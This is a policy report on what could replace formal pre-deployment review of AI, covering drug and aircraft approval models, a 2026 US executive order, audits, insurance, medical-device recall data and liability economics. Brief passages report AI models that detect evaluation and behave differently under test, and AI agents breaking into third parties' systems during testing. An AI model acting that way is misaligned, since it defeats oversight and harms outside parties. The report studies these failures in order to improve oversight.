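# Alternatives to formal pre-deployment review for AI in finance, biotechnology and defence

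## What is formal pre-deployment review, and what might replace it?

In a formal pre-deployment review, a body that can refuse, delay or restrict the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system examines the system before anyone uses it. Banks use AI to score loan applicants and flag fraud, biotechnology firms use it to design molecules and interpret medical scans, and armed forces use it to sift intelligence and identify targets. In the United States, a bank's own model-validation staff usually review its systems, and supervisors such as the Federal Reserve inspect their work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the reviewer in biotechnology for medical products. In defence, the reviewers are the military's test offices and the senior officials who approve new weapons.

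Many AI systems reach users without formal pre-deployment review. Five other mechanisms might perform some of its functions: continuous monitoring, audits, certification, insurance and post-deployment reporting. Review has more than one function, and how much of it these mechanisms can replace depends on what those functions are.

### The power to refuse

An examination counts as review only if the developer needs the examiner's consent. Several common practices resemble review and lack this feature.

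One alternative is the developer's own assessment. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill produced a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat. Its control laboratory cleared the product after checking flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates. Nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The laboratory could have stopped the shipment, but it worked for the seller and chose its own tests.

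In voluntary testing, an outside body examines a model but cannot block its release, even if it finds a serious flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

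Advice also differs from review, because an adviser may be independent and rigorous but someone else makes the decision. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess AI models and supply evidence to government agencies, which would conduct the review and keep the final decision.

### Five functions

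Formal pre-deployment review produces evidence by requiring tests that a developer in a hurry might skip and by letting an outsider influence which tests are run. The reviewer can also veto deployment, so a bad result has a consequence.

Approval normally covers a stated use, so review determines what a system may do. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, and a bank's validators may accept a model for credit cards but reject it for mortgages. Limiting use is often more useful than a plain yes or no, because few systems are either safe or dangerous in every setting.

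The prospect of refusal also deters weak submissions. A developer who expects hard questions tests more thoroughly or doesn't apply. This effect is difficult to measure, because a low refusal rate may result from lax review or from weak applications having been deterred.

Finally, review establishes who is responsible. The applicant vouches for the evidence and an official signs the decision, so there is someone to question after an accident.

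A replacement for review might perform one of these functions well and leave the others undone. For example, a published test result provides evidence but doesn't give anyone a veto, while an emergency ban acts as a veto with little evidence behind it.

### Approval on the model of drugs and aircraft

The fullest version of review is approval regulation, which *Certified Safe* defines as a regime in which a firm cannot legally market, or in some cases even develop, a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. US drug law became approval regulation in stages. After the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress passed the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. After thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects mainly outside the United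 States, amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme for AI that borrows mostly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. It covers any model whose planned training exceeds a large threshold of computation. Before training starts, the developer must obtain an authorisation covering the model's details, a timetable, forecasts of its capabilities and agreed security measures. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for deployment and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the system safe afterwards. The scheme includes all five functions and starts well before release. The early start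 matters because a developer can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it.

According to the proposal, four features of the industry favour such a scheme. Frontier developers follow a fairly standard sequence of steps, few of them can afford to train the most capable models, developers know far more about their products than the government does, and national security already calls for protection against theft. The proposal also relies on aviation's record of two deaths in US commercial flying between 2010 and when it was published in 2024, at more than ten million flights a year. That record is weak evidence for certification itself, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to it. A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, and approving aircraft designs could have done little to prevent it.

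In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted that approval regulation, applied simply, would fit frontier AI, for several reasons. The regulated product is hard to define because developers fine-tune a model, connect it to other software and sell it in several versions, whereas a drug is a fixed compound. The harms are deeply uncertain, and a trial has to be designed to detect particular harms. Risks can spread from one user to people who never chose the product. Responsibility is divided among many parties, including those who train a model, those who adapt it and those who deploy it.

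The two positions are closer than they first appear. *Certified Safe* lists as obstacles the difficulty of writing a complete set of requirements and of designing experiments that reliably show each one is met, and its first recommendation is to improve evaluation techniques. Carpenter and Ezell also looked to better testing, and to lessons from other kinds of regulation, as ways round the problems they described. Both positions depend on whether tests can separate safe systems from unsafe ones, because if tests cannot do so, a veto delays safe and unsafe systems alike.

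Developers disagree about how much power a reviewer should have. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by August 2026 Anthropic supported mandatory testing and giving the government power to block high-risk models. Google preferred that an industry-backed body under federal supervision check voluntary audits, and OpenAI wanted a single federal standard to replace differing state laws.

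### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a procedure that resembles pre-deployment review but gives the government no power to refuse approval. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. Each of these steps is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

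The order counts the window back from the developer's planned release of a model to trusted partners. Since those partners get the model before everyone else, the government's look at it may end well before the public launch. *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, mistakenly described the window as the 30 days before a model becomes public.

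Measured against the five functions, the order supplies some evidence, but only on cyber capability, and it keeps the benchmark secret. The Congressional Research Service pointed to possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. The order gives some influence over who may use a model early, through the choice of partners. It offers little deterrence, because a developer with a weak model can stay away. The NSA director is clearly responsible for the designation, but nobody in government has to sign a decision to release. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the same director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors.

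The order gave agencies 60 days to write a framework setting out the practical terms. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. The White House finished the framework at the start of August and showed it to a group of companies at a briefing. Outsiders know about its scope only through people who attended or heard about that briefing. Fortune (2026) described reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported that it would exempt lower-cost "open" models.

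CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the records, as Allen explained on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government replied by letter on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, citing national security among other grounds. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the letter and its index by the small website Bot Mutiny, lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July among the withheld records.

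Meanwhile the government had shown it could stop a model by other means. In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, and the company took two of its leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access customer by customer. Gao reported both episodes and quoted Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who called the arrangement a soft compliance system in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. The withheld records fit this account, since most are messages to AI developers naming partners cleared for early access. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework.

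Allen went further and argued that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. That is a litigant's reading, and the evidence from June supports a narrower one. Officials can use a veto when sufficiently alarmed, and that power comes from export law and informal pressure rather than the order. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it applied and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. Without published criteria, developers cannot tell what they would have to fix to avoid the same treatment, so this veto does little to improve the systems they seek to release.

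### Why look for alternatives?

Politicians object most readily to the delay. Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring. A 180-day wait is tolerable for a drug that will sell for many years, but much less so for a model that a rival may overtake in the meantime. Waiting can also reduce safety, because the same cyber skills that make a model dangerous can help a hospital or a utility find security flaws in its own software, a use that Executive Order 14409 encourages.

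Reviewers are scarce too. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark or which organisations should do the technical work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes borrowing specialists from research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, though this would take time. *Certified Safe* proposes a computation threshold to reduce the number of systems reviewed, but acknowledges that the threshold may fail to filter out safe models. Such a threshold would also miss a small model used for something consequential, such as deciding which patients a hospital treats first.

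The objection most specific to AI is that the system keeps changing after approval. Developers update models, and customers connect them to new data and tools. Even an unmodified model can deteriorate through drift, meaning a change in inputs, users or surroundings that makes earlier test results a poor guide. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, reviewers may never have seen the version in use. Requiring a new application after each major change can address some of this, but it adds to the delay and takes more of the reviewers' time.

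Review at the point of release can also come too late. Shortly before the White House briefing in August, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into third parties' systems during testing, according to Gao. A review in the weeks before launch would not have protected the owners of those systems.

### The five substitutes

Continuous monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly while it is in use and acting when a measurement crosses a set threshold. A lender might track the default rate among borrowers its model approved and suspend the model if the rate exceeds the threshold.

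An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who did not build it. It may happen before or after release, and the auditor normally reports findings without deciding what happens next.

Certification is a formal statement, usually valid for a limited period, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Some certificates cover the product, and others cover only how a company manages its work.

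Insurance transfers part of a possible loss to an insurer in return for a premium. The insurer has a financial reason to learn how risky the system is, and it can charge more, exclude certain uses or decline to cover it.

Post-deployment reporting is a duty or an invitation to tell an authority about harm or near misses after release. It lets the authority connect events that each user would see as isolated accidents.

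The table sets out what each could contribute in place of review if it worked as intended.

| Substitute | Evidence | Veto | Permitted uses | Deterrence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Yes, from real use | Only by withdrawing a system already in use | Can detect use outside agreed limits | Limited | Only if a named person must act on an alarm |
| Audit | Yes | Only if law or a contract requires a pass | Can check limits that others set | Some, especially if findings are public | Partly: the auditor signs the findings |
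| Certification | Yes, as of the date of assessment | Only if law or buyers require the certificate | Yes, through its stated scope | Yes, where buyers insist on it | Yes, for the certifier and the holder |
| Insurance | Some, from applications and claims | Only where cover is compulsory | Yes, through exclusions | Yes, if the price follows the risk | Settles who pays |
| Post-deployment reporting | Yes, after harm or a near miss | None | None directly | Some, through exposure | Identifies who must report |

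None of the five alternatives can block deployment by itself. Audits, certificates and insurance can do so when somebody makes them a condition of use, as governments do when they forbid uninsured driving. The substitute then becomes a form of review with a private examiner, whose independence matters as much as a regulator's would. Monitoring and reporting yield nothing until the system is running, or at least under trial, so they can shorten a failure but cannot prevent its first occurrence.

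The US government has begun to rely on this second set of tools. On 29 September 2026 it announced an accord with six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as keeping the country on a path of self-regulation through internal controls and independent audits. In October a new federal task force told AI developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the six companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*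 (Stan, 2026) notes.

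## Which failures get through when review is weak?

How much a substitute for pre-deployment review has to do depends on which failures the review would have stopped. AI systems fail in at least eight relevant ways. A competent reviewer would catch some of these before they harmed anyone, but others appear only in use or stay hidden even then.

### Eight kinds of failure

Some systems are never valid for their intended use. More than half of US hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A reviewer who asked for a trial on ordinary hospital patients would have seen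 this, because the flaw existed from the start and was common enough to appear in a modest sample. The flaw is harder to notice once the model is in use, because a doctor who spots sepsis unaided simply treats the patient, and the model's miss is found only when someone compares its alerts with the diagnoses.

Drift begins after a system has passed its tests. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, distinguish changes in the patients from changes in the scanning equipment or its software. Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026), in *PROACTIVE-AI*, give the example of a chest X-ray model cleared in 2020 whose outputs could differ substantially by 2025 because the patients and machines have changed. An army's image classifier would have similar trouble if an enemy repainted its vehicles. Reviewers can't test a system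 on conditions that don't exist yet, but a good reviewer will ask how the developer plans to detect them.

Rare failures escape review because trials are often too small to include one. Suppose a system misreads the scans of one patient in 10,000. A trial of 500 patients has about a 5% chance of including even one such patient, and the developer would need roughly 30,000 patients for a 95% chance. Of the 34 registered trials of AI devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 25 had no more than 500 participants. A widely used system reaches 30,000 patients quickly, but staff at each hospital see only one odd case, and nobody can see the pattern unless someone pools the cases.

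Silent errors get through because the output looks normal and nobody checks the outcome. A bank, for instance, never learns whether an applicant its model rejected would have repaid. Errors in Horizon, an accounting system that Britain's Post Office used from 1999, led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran branches. Horizon was conventional software, but *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses it to illustrate a problem AI shares: the audits that should have exposed the errors took the system's output as the truth.

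Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check, weeks or months later. Bajaj is an independent researcher working from a small sample, and at least one of the scheme's six categories is silent by definition. The sample also excludes incidents that nobody noticed, so the figure is a poor guide to how common silent errors are. More usefully, Bajaj distinguishes silent errors that persist only because nobody installed a known monitor from those that leave no trace in any signal the operator has. A reviewer can demand the missing monitor, or regular manual checks where no monitor would work. Even then, it can take years to tell whether a system's decision on a mortgage was right (a problem known as outcome delay).

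Misuse means using a system for something it cannot safely do, whether by mistake or on purpose. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had invented. A reviewer could have foreseen that people would treat a text generator as a legal database and could have required a warning or a restriction, though other uses are harder to predict. The lawyer's mistake was caught because opposing lawyers check each other's citations, a safeguard most AI users lack.

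Correlated failure happens when many users fail at once because they rely on the same model, data or supplier. If most banks bought one fraud detector, a scam that fooled it would fool all of them on the same day. A reviewer who examines a single bank's application may find that the model is sound, because the danger comes from how many other banks have bought it. People discover the problem when the model is in use, but only after the failure has spread.

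A product can change after release without the deploying company's knowledge. Bajaj's categories include the unannounced supplier update, in which a company builds a product on a language model that another firm hosts, the host replaces the model, and the product's answers change. A reviewer sees such a change only if someone resubmits the product, though medical regulators sometimes approve planned changes in advance. Customers can detect the switch by rerunning their old tests.

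Finally, a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Regulators who relied on that test saw low emissions, and measurements on the road later exposed the deception.

The table assumes a competent reviewer with enough time and access, and users who pay ordinary attention.

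| Failure | Would competent review see it? | Would use reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never valid for the intended use | Yes, with a test in the intended setting | Only if someone compares outputs with outcomes |
| Drift | No, but a reviewer can require a plan to watch for it | Yes, if someone keeps measuring |
| Rare failures | Seldom, because trials are too small | Yes, if users pool their cases |
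| Silent errors | Partly: a reviewer can ask who will check the outputs | Not until an audit, a complaint or a court case |
| Misuse | The foreseeable kinds | Often, once someone else suffers or objects |
| Correlated failure | Not from one applicant's file | Yes, after many users have failed together |
| Changes after release | Only if changes return to the reviewer | Yes, if customers repeat earlier tests |
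| Different behaviour under test | Not reliably | Possibly, through checks on real work |

Review has its clearest advantage over learning from use when a system was never valid for its purpose. If light review causes harm, the harm should therefore appear first among products that reach the market without being tested in the setting where people will use them. AI-enabled medical devices allow a rough check of this, because the FDA publishes a list of them and a database of recalls.

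### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Most of these devices reach US patients through a light form of review. Under the FDA's 510(k) pathway, a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Of the 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, Windecker and colleagues found that 877 had come through 510(k) and two through premarket approval. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that they had done none for 218. For the other 180, it was unclear whether they had done one. Even the reported studies may be weak evidence, since only 12 of the 505 were randomised trials and the public summary omitted the study's design for 259.

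Evidence that the devices help patients is even scarcer. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for it across 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 to a registered trial and only three to a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They found the registrations through links in FDA summaries, so they would have missed any registered trial that the summaries didn't link to. They also caution that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove poor oversight, since the FDA has other ways of monitoring devices.

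In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues asked whether devices without clinical validation are recalled more often. In November 2024 they matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events. After adjusting for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

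They also found that 79 of the events, or 43.4%, occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This figure is a share of recall events, not of devices, and a single device can account for many events. The same team estimated that 96.6% of devices got through their first year without a recall. The comparison with other devices is also weak, because so many of the AI devices were new. A device cleared in 2023 cannot have a fifth-year recall by 2024, so early recalls will be overrepresented.

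*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models the time from authorisation to recall for the 903 devices that Windecker's team had catalogued. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The table gives the raw counts and the model's estimates for a typical case, a North American radiology device that combines hardware with software and has no safety reports.

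| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year recall risk, typical device (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2 to 12.7) |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6 to 16.8) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6 to 19.2) |

Devices without a reported study had about three times the raw recall rate of devices with one, but the gap narrows sharply after adjustment for other characteristics. For devices with missing study information, the hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur among devices not yet recalled) was 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 and is therefore compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still counted the result as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio exceeded 1. They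 did not list an association for the 218 devices with explicitly no study, although the estimated ratio for that group was also above 1.

The two teams worked from almost the same list of devices, so their results are not independent confirmations of each other.

### Do recalls measure weak review?

A recall happens when someone notices a defect and a company acts on it. Grasel and colleagues point out that most recalls are voluntary and that the FDA rarely has to order one. Companies can also repair software through an ordinary update, which Lee and colleagues count only if the company labelled it a recall. Silent errors may never reach the database. A badly tested device with few users can therefore have no recalls on record.

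Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, and their adjusted odds of recall were 5.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch faster. Larger sales could also produce this pattern, since more users have more chances to notice a fault.

Hardware could also explain the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. After adjustment, the combined devices had 4.45 times the hazard of recall (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66), the largest ratio in the model. A company that adds an AI feature to a scanner may see no need for a separate clinical study, and the scanner's motors and cables can fail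 whatever the AI does. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and found a much weaker link between recalls and missing evidence than Lee and colleagues, who did not adjust for it.

Their adjustment may also have removed part of the effect under study. The model controls for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor testing causes these problems and they lead to recalls, controlling for them hides some of the effect of poor testing on recalls. The true ratio could be larger than 1.39, but how much larger cannot be determined from these data.

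Research on medical devices in general gives a stronger reason for caution. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration ... Review*, followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Devices that had passed the stricter premarket approval had 2.74 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44), and 7.30 times the hazard for the most serious class of recall (4.39 to 12.13). The riskiest products go through the stricter review, and manufacturers and regulators watch them more closely afterwards, so the higher hazard does not mean that clinical trials make devices dangerous. This is a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from which devices are in each group rather than from the review itself. Devices with and without clinical studies may differ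 in similar ways, which could bias comparisons between them in either direction.

AI devices are not recalled unusually often either. The two teams found recall rates of 4.8% and 6.3%, lower than the 11.4% among 45,182 other 510(k) devices in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* and well below the 16.1% that Dubin and colleagues found for radiology devices. AI devices are newer and mostly software, so the low rate is weak evidence that they are safer.

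Manufacturers have recalled AI devices that had no reported clinical evidence more often than devices that had it, but nobody has shown how much stricter review would have reduced the difference.

### When the FDA relaxed its review

Rule changes offer better evidence than comparisons between devices because researchers can follow the same type of product before and after the change. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class between 1980 and 2015 with similar types that it left alone or moved later.

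Moving a device type from Class III to Class II replaced premarket approval with the lighter 510(k) process. Serious adverse events did not change consistently, although Rogers's preferred estimate suggested a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. Moving a device type from Class II to Class I generally required little of manufacturers beyond registering their facilities. After this change, hospitalisations were 61 to 71% lower than expected based on the comparison device types.

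Rogers attributes this fall mainly to legal liability. A company that made a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing to its compliance with FDA rules. Once the device moved to Class I, the company lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large companies, which have enough assets to pay damages. A 2015 relaxation that left liability unchanged did not detectably improve safety.

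The age of the technology also mattered. Rogers's fitted estimates imply that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops worsening safety once the type has been around for about 30 years, and that moving one from Class II to Class I stops worsening safety at about 63 years. By then manufacturers know how the product tends to fail and have written standards that reflect this.

The FDA chose which device types to regulate less strictly, so the results apply to products it already considered suitable for lighter regulation. Most of the safety estimates use raw counts of adverse events, which don't account for how often doctors used the devices. Rogers could adjust for use in only 15 of the types that moved to Class I, and too few of the types that moved to Class II had the necessary data. In comments on an earlier version of *Regulating the Innovators*, Fiedler, an economist at the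 Brookings Institution, described the adverse-event results for the move to Class II as mixed and somewhat noisy.

The age pattern is a reason for caution about AI. Soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing, two of the products in the study, had long histories before the FDA relaxed its rules, but Grasel and colleagues report that the FDA had cleared more than 80% of the AI devices on the market in July 2025 within the previous five years. The liability explanation also depends on injured people being able to identify the cause and make the manufacturer pay. That is plausible for a faulty scanner, harder for a borrower whom an opaque model turned down, and seldom realistic for someone harmed by a military system.

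### What a strong review would still miss

Strict review lets many defects through. Dubin and colleagues estimated a 32% probability that a device with premarket approval would be recalled within nine years. Part of the reason is the quality of the trials. Dubin's team cites earlier work in which only 27% of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices were randomised. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, covers research on 113 of the most serious US recalls from 2005 to 2009, of which 71% involved devices cleared through 510(k). The researchers who studied the recalls thought that premarket approval might have exposed some of the risks sooner, but its trials may also have been too small to reveal the malfunctions.

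Tests of AI often cover too little of the deployed system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that developers usually evaluate a model on fixed data, whereas a deployed system also includes data feeds, other software and the people who act on its output. Those people adapt to the system, which can change the data it receives. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were the most common type reported for recalled AI devices, affecting 12 of the 43. Usage problems were associated with 3.33 times the hazard of recall, though the interval was wide (0.97 to 10.71). A test of the software alone would have missed many such problems.

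A reviewer can also choose the wrong measurement. Bajaj describes research on AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. A reviewer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the loss of variety.

The International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly concluded in 2026 that current testing techniques often fail to anticipate how systems perform in the real world, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The experts also found that some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the announcement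 of the findings. This makes AI harder to review than a drug or a contact lens.

That finding shows that models have the ability, but not how often they use it or how much harm results. Even so, the usual remedy for a doubtful test, running more cases, adds little if the model can recognise them all as tests, so a reviewer would need trials that closely resemble real work. Auditors and certifiers who rely on staged tests have the same problem. A model is less likely to mistake real work for a test, but records of that work help only if someone can tell from them that the system did something wrong.

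## When can a check after release do the work of a check before it?

Checking systems before release holds back sound ones along with defective ones, but waiting until after release lets some harm happen before anyone acts. Economists have studied this choice for drugs, aircraft, pollution and company mergers, and their models show which facts should decide it. A simple rule can combine most of them into one comparison.

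### Liability or regulation?

The oldest check after release is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares it with safety rules that officials set in advance and identifies four considerations that should determine which to use.

Whether a check after release can replace one before it depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A company that understands its product better than officials do can choose precautions to suit it, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to. AI developers usually know more than governments, but a regulator that collects reports from hundreds of hospitals may know more about a rare fault than any one hospital does.

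Liability also deters a company less when the harm could exceed what it can pay. A firm with $20 million in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $20 million of harm or $2 billion, so the larger harm gives it no extra reason to be careful unless it must carry insurance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build artificial general intelligence, argues that liability for an existential catastrophe is worthless because nobody would be alive to pay. It proposes that the leading developer set aside a large sum before deployment, for example with an independent custodian, and recover it only once the system has proved safe.

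Even a rich company may never be sued, because victims may not know what harmed them or may each lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If a faulty credit model overcharged a million borrowers by $20 each, few would notice the error and even fewer would sue.

The remaining consideration is administrative cost. Officials must check compliance with a safety rule whether or not anything goes wrong, whereas under negligence law courts judge a company's conduct only after harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) later showed in a simple model that this feature of negligence law reduces enforcement costs.

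Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models how knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit interact. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across companies and must set one standard for all of them. A company facing liability bases its precautions on the harm or its own assets, whichever is smaller, multiplied by its chance of being sued. A company that could cause $100 million of harm, has $20 million in assets and faces a 50% chance of a suit therefore takes care as if only $10 million were at stake. The regulator's standard doesn't weaken with a company's assets or its chance of being sued, but it is set for the average company, so it is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

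In many cases the best policy combines regulation before release with liability after it. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would otherwise need, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to take more precautions than the standard requires. Liability is enough on its own where victims always sue and companies can always pay damages, but it adds nothing where companies have few assets or victims rarely sue, and policy then has to rely on regulation alone.

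These results assume that courts measure harm correctly. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, considered courts that make mistakes. Unpredictable lawsuits deter firms from useful activities as well as dangerous ones. If society gains more from innovation than the innovators do, it may be worth gathering some information about risks in advance and setting standards based on it.

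### Learning before and after release

Companies in Shavell's basic model already know how much harm they could do. With a new AI system, the developer and the regulator may both be unsure how much harm it could do, so it matters when they find out.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator who discovers an activity's true effect only after it begins. The regulator can block the activity at the start, or allow it for one period and then decide whether to make the firm undo it. The firm pays to undo it, and the regulator counts that cost as a loss to society. Blocking at the start is right only if the activity is harmful on average and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount.

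A system that is harmful on average can still be worth releasing if the cost of removing it is low enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system would run for four years, with a 60% chance of costing society $10 million a year and a 40% chance of providing a benefit of $10 million a year. In the first year, the average loss is $2 million. If the regulator then removes the system whenever it proves harmful, the average gain over the other three years is $12 million, which leaves an overall gain of $10 million before removal costs. Because the system has a 60% chance of needing removal, a removal cost of about $16.7 million would cancel that gain. If removal costs more than that, the regulator should block the system at the start.

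Waiting is the better choice in the model because one period of use shows whether a system is harmful and nobody can test it beforehand. But a system whose errors go unnoticed might run for all four years without anyone learning whether it was harmful.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models gradual learning both before and after release. A product is either good or bad for society, and evidence arrives as a noisy signal that tends to rise if the product is good and fall if it is bad. The firm pays for tests before release. After release, evidence is free and may arrive at a different speed, but a bad product does harm while that evidence comes in.

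The ideal policy sets three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. To illustrate with invented numbers, the firm might abandon testing if the probability fell to 20%, release the product if it reached 90%, and withdraw it if it later fell to 40%. The withdrawal threshold lies between the other two because a product can be too risky to keep selling but still worth testing, since tests cost money but harm nobody in the model.

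Without regulation, the firm would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, since it earns as much from a bad product as from a good one. Liability changes this by charging the firm for as long as a bad product stays on the market. If the firm captures the whole social value of a good product, charging it for the full harm of a bad one produces the ideal result. But other people often share the benefit, as when a vaccine protects those who never took it. Full liability then makes the firm give up on products that society would want it to keep testing.

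A regulator with the power of withdrawal can remove a product when the evidence becomes unfavourable. The firm keeps what it earned before the withdrawal, so it continues testing for longer than it would under a liability rule that led to withdrawal at the same point. Authorisation lets the regulator control release as well as withdrawal.

The best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. When that benefit is small, the regulator should use the ideal thresholds for release and withdrawal, and add some liability to stop firms from spending too long on poor prospects. When it is large, the regulator should drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient than the ideal, so that firms keep developing such products. Approval beats liability in this model because it preserves the incentive to innovate, and the size of the danger matters less than one might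 expect.

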